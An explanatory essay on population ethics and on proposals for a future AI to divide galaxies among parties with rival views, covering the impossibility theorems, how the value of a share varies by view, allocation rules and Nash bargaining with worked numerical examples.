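# Dividing future resources among people with rival views on population ethics

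## Population ethics and why rival views lead to proposals to divide resources

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, how many people will exist and how well they will live. Examples include whether to have another child and how much to spend on keeping the Earth able to support large populations. Most ethical questions concern how to treat a given set of people, but these choices determine who the people are. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how to compare the results.

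Some writers on advanced AI now propose dividing resources instead of trying to settle the dispute. An AI that serves several parties would give each one a share of the available resources, up to whole galaxies, and each party would follow its own view within its share. A single choice illustrates the reasons for this.

### One galaxy under six kinds of view

Suppose humanity can either leave a nearby uninhabited galaxy empty or settle it with a trillion people. Nearly all of them would have excellent lives, but an incurable disease would make life not worth living for one in a million. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023), a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, uses a nearly identical case. Suppose also that welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it, has a scale on which lives above zero are worth living. The happy settlers are at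 80 and the million sick ones at −100. A population view is a view about how good or bad outcomes are when they differ in who exists, how many people exist and how well they live.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, which is the number of people *N* times their average welfare *Q*. The settled galaxy's total is just under 80 trillion and the empty one's is zero, so a totalist would settle the galaxy. The miserable lives subtract only 100 million. The best-known objection to this view is that it implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any world of excellent lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. With the figures above, a world of 801 trillion people at a welfare level of 0.1 would be better than the galaxy of excellent lives.

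Critical-level views block that result by holding that a new life adds value only to the extent that it exceeds some level α. The formula becomes *N* × (*Q* − α), and the total view is the special case where α is zero. The galaxy is still well worth filling if α is 20, but is better left empty if α is 90, even though almost everyone in it would be glad to be alive. Even with α at 20, adding thirteen people at a level of 10, all with lives worth living, counts for −130, which is worse than the −120 for adding one person in torment at −100. Philosophers call this troubling implication the Sadistic Conclusion. A variant, the critical-range view, replaces the single level with a range, and adding a life within that range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before.

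On the total and critical-level views, we can judge the value of filling the galaxy without knowing what is happening outside it. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call such views additive, because these views take the value of a world to be the sum of what each thing in it contributes independently.

The average view ranks outcomes only by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so it is not additive. The new galaxy is good if people elsewhere average 60, because it raises the overall average, but bad if they average 90, because it lowers it. The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but few philosophers defend it, partly because it implies, for example, that if a world's only person is in agony, creating a million more people in very slightly milder agony would improve it.

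Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. They value a population by multiplying its average welfare by a function of its size that rises steeply at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Someone who holds such a view would reason much like a totalist in a nearly empty universe, and so would fill the galaxy, but would care mainly about average welfare in a crowded one. In some versions, extra happy lives add less and less value, while extra miserable lives remain just as bad. Chappell and colleagues point out that, on these versions, a good world with a billion happy people and one miserable person becomes bad if both numbers are multiplied by a large enough factor. Settling the first galaxy could therefore make the universe better, while settling the thousandth, with an identical population, could make it worse.

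On person-affecting views, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway. Jan Narveson's slogan is "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". None of the settlers exists yet, so their happiness is no reason to create them. Many who hold such views also accept an asymmetry: creating a miserable person is bad, though creating a happy one is not good. With this asymmetry, the galaxy should stay empty because of the million sick settlers, unless existing people have enough to gain from settling it. Without it, the choice is neutral, and on some versions the two outcomes are not comparable.

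This neutrality is hard to state without contradiction. *Population Axiology* (2017), Hilary Greaves's survey of the field, repeats John Broome's argument that if adding a person at level 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and adding the same person at level 100 does too, then the two additions are equally good, which is plainly false. One repair is to count any shortfall from the best life a person could have had as a harm. But then how two options compare can depend on whether a third is available. Setting aside the sick settlers, filling the galaxy at level 80 would be harmless if the only alternative were to leave it empty. If the same settlers could instead live at level 95, filling it at 80 would be worse than leaving it empty.

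Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The strictest is negative utilitarianism, which holds that only minimising suffering matters, so a negative utilitarian would leave the galaxy empty. Milder versions give happiness some weight, and whether they favour leaving the galaxy empty depends on how much. In this example, the galaxy breaks even for someone who counts a unit of misery about 800,000 times as heavily as a unit of happiness. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding (2024), who defend suffering-focused ethics, reject the idea of a break-even point for the worst suffering because they do not see how adding goods elsewhere could make up for it. They also think there is nothing wrong with empty space, because no one is there to miss anything.

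Thomas Hurka objects that negative utilitarians would have to prefer nothing at all to a world of billions of ecstatic people in which one person has a brief toothache. This objection is stronger against views that count every discomfort than against Knutsson and Vinding, whose main concern is severe suffering. Leaving a galaxy empty also differs from killing everyone in an inhabited one, and many suffering-focused views include rights or duties that forbid killing.

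### The impossibility theorems

Parfit found none of the views he examined satisfactory and hoped that someone would eventually discover a better one, which he called Theory X. A series of impossibility theorems has since made such a discovery look unlikely. Each theorem proves that no ranking of populations can meet all of several conditions that seem hard to deny.

Parfit gives an argument that starts with a billion people at welfare level 100. Adding a billion others at 80, at no cost to the first group, seems no worse. Two billion people at 92 would be better still, since total welfare, average welfare and equality are all higher. Two billion people at 92 are therefore better than one billion at 100, and repeating the steps leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than the original billion. Avoiding this conclusion requires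 rejecting a step. Averagists and critical-level theorists say that adding people with good lives can make things worse. Totalists accept the conclusion, and Greaves notes that doing so avoids every impossibility theorem so far. Theodore Sider constructed a view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and keeps the first step, but it implies that taking 40 units of welfare from someone at 100 and giving them to someone at 20 makes the world worse. Choosing a population view therefore seems to mean choosing which intuition one is most willing to give up.

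The theorems may be weaker than they look. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, argues that several of them work like the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. If "better" is vague in the way "heap" is, some of the theorems' conditions become less compelling. He admits that his models of such a view do not look very promising. A more recent proposal, *Eigenism* (2026), weights lives by their connection to an existing community, so that the contribution of any number of barely happy strangers has an upper bound. This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion but introduces a partiality that totalists will not accept.

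### Whether any view is the correct one

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realists deny this, and on their view more work may not end the deadlock in population ethics. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought doubt that, if anti-realism is true, people would come to agree even if they could reflect for as long as they liked with superintelligent help. They think ethics has too many "free parameters", settings that a complete moral outlook needs but that logic and shared human preferences do not fix. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are the most valuable and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The method of reflection has its own free parameters, such as how much weight to give first intuitions against a theory's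 simplicity. Population ethics adds more, such as where the critical level lies and whether misery counts double or 800,000 times.

Another anti-realist argument applies specifically to creating people. Suppose morality is about respecting and advancing people's interests and goals. This gives reasonably clear guidance for a fixed group, but not when a choice determines who will exist, because the interests that should inform the choice then depend on it. We can ask existing people what they want done with a distant galaxy, and we can imagine asking the people who might live there, but the possible inhabitants would disagree. Some would gladly accept a small risk of misery for a likely happy life, while others would rather never exist than take that risk. Without a standard of value independent of everyone's concerns, nothing determines whose answer should prevail. A person who wants to do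 good with a galaxy therefore has to decide whose perspective to adopt, and the totalist, the negative utilitarian and the defender of a person-affecting view have each made a defensible decision.

Even if no view of population ethics is correct, it does not follow that people with rival views should tolerate one another. An anti-realist totalist can grant that her view is one choice among several and still want every galaxy used as it recommends. The conclusion that no one view should get all the resources requires a further premise, either that people should respect one another's considered goals or that compromise is safer than a contest.

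Realists believe that one population view is correct, so parties who hold the others are mistaken and any galaxies given to them may be wasted. A realist therefore has reason to want a long period of reflection before anyone divides resources. Forethought considers convergence more likely if realism is true, but warns that people who learn the correct view may find it alien and not act on it. A realist who is unsure which view is correct can still support a division as a hedge.

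### From disagreement to division

So far these disputes have mattered little in practice, because people with different ultimate values mostly want the same next steps. Good health, for example, is useful whether one thinks a good life consists in pleasure or in getting what one wants. Forethought expects this overlap to shrink as technology allows people to pursue their exact goals. A life designed to maximize pleasure may have little in common with one designed to satisfy preferences.

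Space raises the amount at stake. *Stratified Utopia*, an October 2025 essay, cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which humanity would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before meeting alien civilisations. With the example's figures, even 100,000 galaxies would hold a hundred quadrillion happy people and a hundred billion miserable ones. *if stars were given out today* calculates that if humanity divided every star it could affect in proportion to present wealth, people worth less than $10,000 would each get the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the Milky Way.

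Such claims already appear in policy scenarios. In the epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, people hold and trade galaxies. A July 2026 reply, *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, objects that a thousand galaxies can support roughly a thousand times as much life or happiness as one, so whoever loses out in the first allocation loses on that scale, perhaps permanently.

Any AI that helps make these decisions will probably act on behalf of more than one person or group (its principals). *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the preferences all principals share dwindle rapidly as their number grows, and that aligning an AI with them has to become a kind of negotiation. The AI could handle population ethics in four obvious ways.

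One option is to pick a single view and apply it everywhere. This is simple, but it leaves people who hold other views with nothing. *Stratified Utopia* notes that a decision-maker who follows whichever theory she finds most probable will give the whole cosmos to a theory even if she is only 51 per cent confident in it. Picking one view is also politically dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that total utilitarianism is far more common among AI developers than among the public, and that a small group could impose it on people who reject it.

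Averaging the views requires a common scale. If the totalist scores the galaxy at 80 trillion and a party that counts only misery scores it at −100 million, the sum is positive and the totalist wins. If the second party expresses its score in units a million times smaller, the score becomes −100 trillion and that party wins, even though neither party's ranking has changed. Whoever sets the exchange rate between the units in effect chooses the winner, so parties who disagree about population ethics will also disagree about the units.

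A lottery would give each view a chance of controlling all the resources, perhaps in proportion to its support, without requiring an exchange rate between views. But only one party would get anything, so anyone who could have been nearly satisfied with a single galaxy would take a large and unnecessary risk of getting nothing.

The remaining option is to split the resources, and Forethought gives an example in which this works very well. People with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, total utilitarians settle all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups get nearly everything they wanted. *Stratified Utopia* argues similarly that someone who cares about family, friends and sacred places can get almost all of that from 1 per cent of the cosmos, while someone who wants as much welfare as possible loses only 1 per cent by giving up that share. The value of a share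 thus varies greatly between views, and splitting works best when the parties want different things.

Critics doubt that the party with the smaller share would be safe. AI Frontiers discusses a proposal by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that would give 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds with an enormous capacity for welfare and 0.01 per cent to humans. AI Frontiers objects that nobody can control the future that precisely, and that committed utilitarians would probably risk the humans if they had to choose between human survival and cosmic welfare.

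### Pareto improvements and the fallback outcome

A division of resources is easiest to defend if it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one party considers it better than no division and no party considers it worse. An AI that combines moral theories by formula is not guaranteed to find such improvements. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines methods that weigh several theories and adjust the weights to the situation. It proves that a class of these methods can fail to rank one option above another even when every theory they combine does.

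Whether a division counts as an improvement also depends on what one compares it with. The natural comparison is what would happen if the parties reached no agreement, which could be a war, a race to settle the nearest galaxies, or a takeover by the strongest party. This fallback affects the terms of a deal too, because a party that would do well without one has little reason to accept a modest share. Forethought adds that the balance of power, and with it the fallback, can shift over time.

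A party that cares only about its own share prefers whichever outcome gives it more. Population views are seldom like that, since they concern how good the whole world is. Suppose a totalist party and a negative utilitarian party can both reach ten galaxies like the one above. If they fail to agree, they fight, which makes four galaxies uninhabitable, and a coin toss decides who controls the other six. The totalists would settle three galaxies on average if they fought and five if they split the galaxies evenly, so they prefer to split. The negative utilitarians would leave their own five galaxies empty, but they want as few miserable lives as possible anywhere, including in the totalists' galaxies. The fight leads to three million such lives on average and the split to five million, so they will prefer to fight unless the fight itself causes a great deal of suffering.

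An equal division is therefore not a Pareto improvement here. It would become one if the totalists also agreed to halve the rate of the disease in their own galaxies. That would leave 2.5 million miserable lives, fewer than the fight would. The totalists would still gain as long as they gave up less than two galaxies' worth of happy lives for the treatment.

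## What a share of resources is worth under each population view

The negative utilitarians in the last example received half the galaxies but still had reason to fight, because the misery they wanted to prevent was in the other half. A division's value to a party depends on what the party can do with its own share and on how much it minds or welcomes what others do with theirs. A *spillover* is the effect that events in one party's share have on how good the world is according to another party's view.

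On some views, the values of the two parts add. If *v* is the value that a party places on what happens in a region, the world is worth *v*(own share) + *v*(all other shares) to that party. This works only if the party can judge one region without knowing what the others contain, as it can on the total view. Philosophers call this property separability, and Tarsney and Thomas define it with three populations. Suppose X and Y are groups we could create, and Z is everyone who will exist either way. A view is separable if X with Z is better than Y with Z exactly when X is better than Y, so we can ignore Z when comparing X and Y.

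Few population views are separable. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) cites a proof that, under some standard conditions, the only separable views are the total view, critical-level views and versions of these that give extra weight to the worse off. One condition is that making anyone better off at nobody's expense improves the world. Negative utilitarians reject this condition for people who are already happy, but their view is also separable because they add up misery region by region.

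A party with a separable view can still care what its neighbours do. A negative utilitarian, for example, can assess each galaxy on its own and object to what happens in most of them.

### An illustration with four shares

In an invented example, four parties divide 100 units of resources equally. The totalists use their 25 units to create 2,475 people at welfare +2, but with so few resources per person they cannot avoid also creating 25 people at −5. The averagists create 25 people at +100. The person-affecting party creates nobody and uses its share to keep the ten existing people at +50. The suffering-focused party, which is negative utilitarian, supports nobody with its share. The world then has 2,535 people, a total welfare of 7,825 and an average of about 3.1.

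| Party | What it counts | Own share | Other shares | Whole world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalists | Sum of all welfare | 4,825 | 3,000 | 7,825 |
| Averagists | Average welfare of everyone | 100 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Person-affecting party | Welfare of the ten existing people | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Suffering-focused party | Misery, as a negative number | 0 | −125 | −125 |

The averagists' row does not add up because averages cannot be summed, which turns out to be a serious problem for them.

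### Totalists and critical-level theorists

The total view is linear in resources, so doubling a share doubles its value, however large the share already is. The totalists get 193 units of welfare from each unit of resources, so they could produce 19,300 with all 100 units. They hold a quarter of the resources but get about 40 per cent of that maximum, because they also value the other parties' happy lives.

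Totalists may do less well in reality than in the example. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay that Fin Moorhouse co-wrote for MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), argues that linear views are "fussy", meaning that very few futures come close to the best by their standards. One reason is that we could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. The other is that the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all others. In the example, the averagists' share produces about half as much welfare per unit of resources as the totalists' share. If it produced only a thousandth as much, totalists would get little more than the value of their own quarter.

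There is little evidence for such a wide gap. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak evidence about minds nobody has built yet. A better argument is that matter can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways, and it would be a coincidence if the arrangements other parties chose were also the ones totalists value most.

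Critical-level views are linear too, but they can count modestly happy people in another party's share as making the outcome worse. With the critical level α at 1, the totalists' share is still worth 2,325. With α at 5, it is worth −7,675, and a critical-level party would object to it far more than the suffering-focused party does, mostly because of the 2,475 people who are glad to be alive.

### Averagists

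The averagists' share contains the best lives in the world, but it raises the world average only from 2.1 to 3.1. If the totalists had left their share empty, the average would have been 85.7. By the averagists' own standard, leaving the totalists' share empty would be worth about 85 times as much as everything the averagists did with their 25 units.

The averagists may also be using those units badly. Suppose the same resources could support 250 people at +15 instead of 25 people at +100. Switching would raise the world average from 3.09 to 3.29, but an averagist who looked only at her own share would refuse, since the average there would drop from 100 to 15. If the totalists' share were empty, the same switch would lower the world average from 85.7 to 16.3. The averagists therefore cannot tell how to use their share until they know what the totalists are doing.

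Tarsney and Thomas prove a general result that explains the reversal. When the population outside a choice is large enough, averagists should rank their options as critical-level theorists do, with the critical level set at the average welfare of the people outside. Call that average *c*. Adding a group to the world produces a new average of

*c* + (the sum of each newcomer's welfare minus *c*) ÷ (the number of people in the world, newcomers included).

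As the outside population grows, the size of the new group makes less difference to the divisor, until only the group's total welfare above *c* matters. In the example, where *c* is 2.1, that total is about 3,220 for the 250 people and about 2,450 for the 25 people, so the larger group ranks higher. With the same *c* but fewer than about 690 people outside, the smaller, happier group would have ranked higher. Variable-value views converge in the same way.

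The actual population outside our control is very large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Most were small and died young, so their average welfare was probably near zero and perhaps slightly negative. An averagist who takes them into account would act much like a totalist over a wide range of choices. But Nick Bostrom has estimated that a spacefaring civilisation could support 10⁵² lives, so past animals are too few to settle how to use whole galaxies. At that scale, whether an averagist would still act like a totalist depends on aliens. The universe appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, nearly all of them are out of reach. Their existence is speculative, and nobody knows how well they live.

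Averagists might prefer to ignore everyone outside their own share. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world better for that of making one's own part of it better. Adding up the averages of separate regions does not work either, because the sum can rise even when everyone becomes worse off. Suppose one region has two people, with welfare levels of 21 and 31, and another has one person at 11. The regional averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. Now the person at 21 moves to the second region, and all three people lose one unit of welfare. The averages rise to 30 and 15, which sum to 45. Tarsney and colleagues use these numbers against a proposal to sum the averages of successive generations, and they extend the objection to any other way of grouping people.

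Parties who care about equality face a related problem, because a division lets some groups live far better than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill list such inequality among the ways a prosperous future could go badly wrong, with some people living short, natural lives while others live extraordinarily long, enhanced ones. On one egalitarian view, the value of an outcome is its total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. The penalty is the population size times the average gap between people's welfare times a constant below one half. With the constant at 0.4, the averagists' share adds 2,500 units of welfare but raises the penalty by about 1,930, so the 25 best lives in the world are worth less than a quarter as much to this egalitarian as to a totalist.

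### The person-affecting party

The ten existing people are at +50, and nothing done with the other shares affects them. If 25 units are all they can use, their party has no reason to want more. Since the party sees no gain in creating happy people, most galaxies would be useless to it once it had provided for everyone alive. A view is *satiable* if its holders can get nearly all they want from a limited amount of resources, so a small share is enough to satisfy them.

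How satiable the party is depends on which people count. Greaves distinguishes presentism, on which only people alive now matter, from actualism, on which everyone who actually exists at any time matters. A presentist is content with the division. An actualist also counts the 2,500 people in the totalists' share, because the totalists do create them. Most of these people are at only +2, and improving their lives could absorb far more than 25 units. Copying raises a similar difficulty. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley bases his objection to these views on cases where one person splits into two. If both successors inherited the standing of an existing person, a party could increase its needs without limit by splitting its members.

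A party that accepts the asymmetry counts the totalists' 25 miserable people, so it values the world at 375 instead of 500. Giving that party more space would not make up the difference.

Existing people may also come to want more. Forethought suggests that enormous wealth could lead people to focus on the preferences that are slowest to be satiated, including selfish ones. Someone who wants ever more copies of herself, or a monument visible from other galaxies, can't be satiated even if she has no interest in creating happy strangers.

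### The suffering-focused party

The suffering-focused party's only use for its share is to keep others from using it. If the totalists had received those 25 units as well, they would have created another 25 miserable people, so the share prevents 125 units of misery. The party would gain from every further unit it kept from the totalists, and in that sense its view is linear too. It would gain nothing by keeping units from the averagists, since nobody in their share is miserable.

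The party would find no suffering to relieve in uninhabited galaxies. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an essay written from a suffering-focused standpoint and last updated in 2021, says that, for all we know, there is suffering only on Earth. It considers a "flawed paradise" in which about 1 per cent of lives are constant misery, the same proportion as in the totalists' share. People who give great weight to creating happiness would rank this future close to a perfect one. Those with a mildly suffering-focused view would rank it about level with today's world continuing unchanged, and those with a strongly suffering-focused view would rank it well below that. The essay adds that the last group may prefer a small paradise confined to Earth over one spanning many galaxies, because expansion carries risks.

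Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that, from some suffering-focused and environmentalist perspectives, settling other star systems could be a moral catastrophe however people divided them. On these views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature preserve.

Those who think happiness can compensate for misery can accept more. In the totalists' share, happiness outweighs misery by 39.6 to 1. A party that counts misery 50 times as heavily as happiness would think this share makes the world worse by 1,300, though it would still judge the world as a whole to be good. MacAskill, allowing for moral uncertainty, tentatively gives misery a weight of between 4 and 10, at which the totalists' share is clearly good. Knutsson rejects such trade-offs, so on his view no number of happy neighbours would make up for the 25.

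### Bounded views

A view is bounded if it limits how good a world can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that parties with bounded views are usually not satiable, though this depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny compared with everything else, so value rises almost linearly over the range that humanity can affect. A party with such a view would in practice want resources as a totalist does. A party with a bounded view is satiable only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to approach.

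How the party combines good and bad also matters. Suppose *x* units of good are worth *x* ÷ (*x* + 500). Value then approaches 1 but never reaches it, and the ten existing people, at +50 each, already provide half of that limit. The whole world in the example contains 7,950 units of happiness and 125 of misery.

- With *joint* aggregation, the party subtracts misery from happiness and then applies the formula. The world scores 0.94.
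- With *separate* aggregation, it applies the formula to happiness and misery individually and then subtracts. The world scores 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74.

The gap widens with scale. If there were four times as many people of every kind, the score would rise to 0.98 under joint aggregation but fall to 0.48 under separate aggregation, because happiness was already close to its limit and misery was still far from its own. A party that aggregates separately starts out satiable and, as the world grows, comes to care mostly about eliminating misery wherever it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an extreme example. If one excellent star system gets more than halfway to the limit for good, and one terrible star system gets equally far towards the limit for bad, then a civilisation spread across all 10²² reachable stars loses more than half of its possible value if just one star system is terrible. Setting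 the limits much higher would make the party more tolerant, but it would then want resources almost as a totalist does.

People who accept joint aggregation with a low limit are the easiest to satisfy. They need few resources of their own, benefit from their neighbours' happiness, and lose little from their neighbours' misery as long as there is much more happiness to outweigh it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such views implausible. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one pleasant society around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a near-ideal one. Applying the limit to humanity's contribution can also mean favouring one gamble over another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. People may hold these views despite the objections. Anyone who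 thinks that a flourishing solar system would be nearly as good as a flourishing universe probably holds a view close to this.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) limits spillovers in a different way, by proposing that an experience adds less value the more similar experiences there are. Two populations whose experiences are nothing alike can be valued separately and their values added together. If the totalists' settlers were near-copies of one another, each additional one would soon add almost nothing, but the averagists' people, being very different from those settlers, would still count almost in full. This view itself gives its supporters a reason to favour dividing resources among parties with different ideals, because uniform galaxies would leave most kinds of good experience unrealised.

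Forethought considers suffering the hardest problem for this view. If suffering also counts for less as it accumulates, a party would hardly object to adding more of a kind that is already widespread. If suffering doesn't count for less, the worst possible outcomes are far worse than the best are good, so the party should devote itself to preventing the worst ones, much as a suffering-focused party would.

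### Why a larger share may not help

If a fifth block of 25 units became available, the totalists would gain 4,825 from it. The averagists could use it to create another 25 people at +100, but that would raise the world average only from 3.1 to 4.0. The person-affecting party, in its presentist form, would have no use for the block. The suffering-focused party would want it only to keep the totalists from using it, and the existing 125 units of misery would remain.

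A division alone therefore satisfies only parties that need little and care little about how others use their shares, such as presentists and people with low, jointly aggregated limits. Totalists would welcome a larger share, but the averagists and the suffering-focused party mainly need the totalists to use theirs differently. The totalists will already have prevented every miserable life that they could prevent by giving up less than 5 units of welfare. Preventing more would go against their own view unless another party offered them something in return.

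## Rules for deciding who gets which resources

What one party can offer another depends on what it starts with, so a division needs a rule for setting initial shares. The main proposals base these shares on how many people hold each view, how much they own, how likely they would be to win a contest, or how much confidence people have in the view.

Different rules can give very different results. For example, in an invented society of 1,000 people, 850 hold a person-affecting view, 100 are totalists and 50 are suffering-focused. The totalists own most of the AI companies, so they are rich and would probably win a fight for control. The person-affecting majority have 80 per cent confidence in their own view and 10 per cent in each of the others. Each minority has 70 per cent confidence in its own view, 20 per cent in the person-affecting view and 10 per cent in the other minority's.

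| Rule | What sets the share | Person-affecting | Totalist | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Number of people | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Wealth | Present holdings | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| Power | Chance of winning a contest | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| Credence | Average confidence in each view | 71% | 16% | 13% |

The totalists would get six times as much under the power rule as under equal shares, and any increase would matter to them, because each additional galaxy is worth as much to them as the last. The person-affecting party needs so little that it would do well under any of the rules. The suffering-focused party gets its largest share under the credence rule, but it should prefer equal shares, which leave the totalists with the fewest galaxies to settle, assuming that the person-affecting party leaves its spare galaxies empty instead of selling them.

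### Equal shares and shares by wealth

If humanity could reach 20 billion galaxies and divided them equally among 8 billion people, each person would get two and a half. Equal shares fit the common belief that everyone deserves the same say, and they protect views that are widespread but have few powerful supporters. The rule requires defining who counts as a person, which becomes harder once people can copy themselves.

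*If stars were given out today* calculates that if stars were divided in proportion to wealth, one dollar would correspond to about 4.4 million stars in the part of the universe we can affect. If people divided only the Milky Way, each star would correspond to about $4,500 of wealth. Elon Musk, who had $432 billion at the end of 2024, would get about 100 million of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, compared with 12 or 13 under an equal division.

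Some people expect something like the wealth rule to take effect without anyone choosing it. According to *On owning galaxies*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner think property rights will survive superintelligence, so that people could exchange shares in AI companies for galaxies. The essay rejects this view as a failure of imagination. If property rights did survive, the wealth rule's main practical advantage would be that owners would keep what they have and nobody would need to agree on a new rule.

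Dividing resources according to wealth would probably favour people who care about scale. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that effective altruists, longtermists and utilitarians are overrepresented among people with wealth, political power or influence over how companies train AI. It gives no figures, but AI Frontiers made a similar claim about total utilitarianism among AI developers. If both are right, this rule would initially give a disproportionate share of distant galaxies to the people who most want to fill them.

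### Claims that people can sell

A scheme can distribute resources widely at first and still end with a distribution close to that of wealth. One example is the Space Governance Plan, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that July 2026 scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is mainly a recommendation, though the AI Futures Project classes the space plan as speculative analysis. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the plan would distribute claims to space resources widely and then let people trade them, including for assets on Earth. The supplement considers releasing the resources in stages and making people wait before they can sell. The scenario's epilogue describes a plan that reserves 10 per cent of resources for people who behaved altruistically.

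In the invented society, the person-affecting party would begin with 85 per cent of the claims but have a use for very few of them. The totalists, with 43 per cent of the wealth on Earth, would be natural buyers. They might end up with nearly all the distant galaxies, more than a direct division by wealth would have given them. Unlike under that division, everyone else would receive something in return. A person with no interest in a galaxy could sell it for a larger house or a longer life.

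With 2 per cent of the wealth, the suffering-focused party could hardly compete, so it might care more about whether people can sell their claims than about the size of its own allocation. A ban on sales, which is supported in the critical reply for other reasons, would leave most galaxies with people who don't want to populate them. According to the reply, nearly everyone would find some use for their share, but even the example it gives, mining the share and sending the output to Earth, would create few new people.

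The reply also raises doubts about the altruism fund. It argues that people who face permanent inequality would probably accumulate what they can instead of behaving well in the hope of a prize, and that any test of altruism would be easy to game. Rival views on population ethics would also lead the parties to disagree about which acts were altruistic. For example, a totalist might nominate someone for founding a vast happy settlement, while a negative utilitarian might nominate someone for preventing such a settlement.

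### Shares by power

Brian Tomasik, whose own priority is reducing suffering, argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that the terms of a compromise will depend on power, whether or not people find this fair. In his account, the terms depend on each side's probability of winning if they fought for everything. A party with a 20 per cent chance of winning has no reason to accept a deal worse for it than that chance, and a party with an 80 per cent chance will not settle for half.

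These probabilities depend on money, political support, technology and how much each side is likely to grow. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow much larger, so he would not want it to settle early for small concessions. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below that. A small party's prospects may likewise worsen while it waits.

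Under a power rule, nobody expects to do better by fighting, as long as the parties agree about the odds. But the rule rewards preparing for a fight. According to the critical reply's summary, the Space Governance Plan warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the period of rapid AI progress competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Equal shares do not create this incentive, because gaining power does not increase anyone's share.

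The parties may also disagree about their odds of winning. Tomasik mentions this as a possible reason why animals fight when they could size each other up and split the prize. If two evenly matched parties each believe they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, together they will demand 120 per cent of the resources. Whether they can still agree depends on how much they would gain from a compromise.

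### The Nash bargaining solution

Tomasik's main example has deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would eliminate most wild habitats to end that suffering. Each side scores complete victory at 100 and complete defeat at 0. Let *W* be the welfarists' score and *D* the ecologists'. Tomasik assumes that the best available compromises lie on the curve

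*D* = 100 − *W*²/100.

At *W* = 50 the ecologists still score 75. The first concessions lower their score only a little because the welfarists can begin with the animals that ecologists value least, such as insects that larger species do not depend on. Later concessions lower it more, by about two points for each of the last few points the welfarists gain.

Now suppose the welfarists have a 20 per cent chance of winning a fight and the ecologists 80 per cent. The fallback is then worth 20 to the welfarists and 80 to the ecologists, and many compromises are better for both. The Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises the product of the two gains, (*W* − 20) × (*D* − 80).

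| Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 |
| 30 | 91 | 110 |
| 33.3 | 88.9 | 118.5 |
| 40 | 84 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 0 |

Tomasik's table, which goes up in steps of two, puts the best compromise at about (34, 88). The exact answer comes from substituting the curve into the product and setting its derivative to zero, which gives 20 + 0.4*W* − 0.03*W*² = 0, so *W* is 33.3 and *D* is 88.9. Compared with fighting, the welfarists gain 13.3 points and the ecologists 8.9.

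Multiplying the gains, unlike averaging them, selects the same compromise whatever units each party uses. If the ecologists multiplied all their scores by a thousand, every product in the table would be a thousand times larger, and the same compromise would still have the largest one. The product is also zero when either party gains nothing, so the solution never gives one side the whole benefit of agreeing.

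The fallback has a large effect on the result. With equal odds, the fallback would be (50, 50) and the Nash solution would move to about (61, 63). The choice of bargaining formula can matter much less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. With the original fallback, it yields about (33.5, 88.8), which is almost the same as the Nash solution.

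The curve also shows how overconfident both sides can be and still reach a deal. If they are evenly matched but each believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a compromise at (60, 64) satisfies both. Agreement becomes impossible only when each puts its own chances above about 62 per cent. If the curve were a straight line between the two victories, any such overconfidence would prevent a deal.

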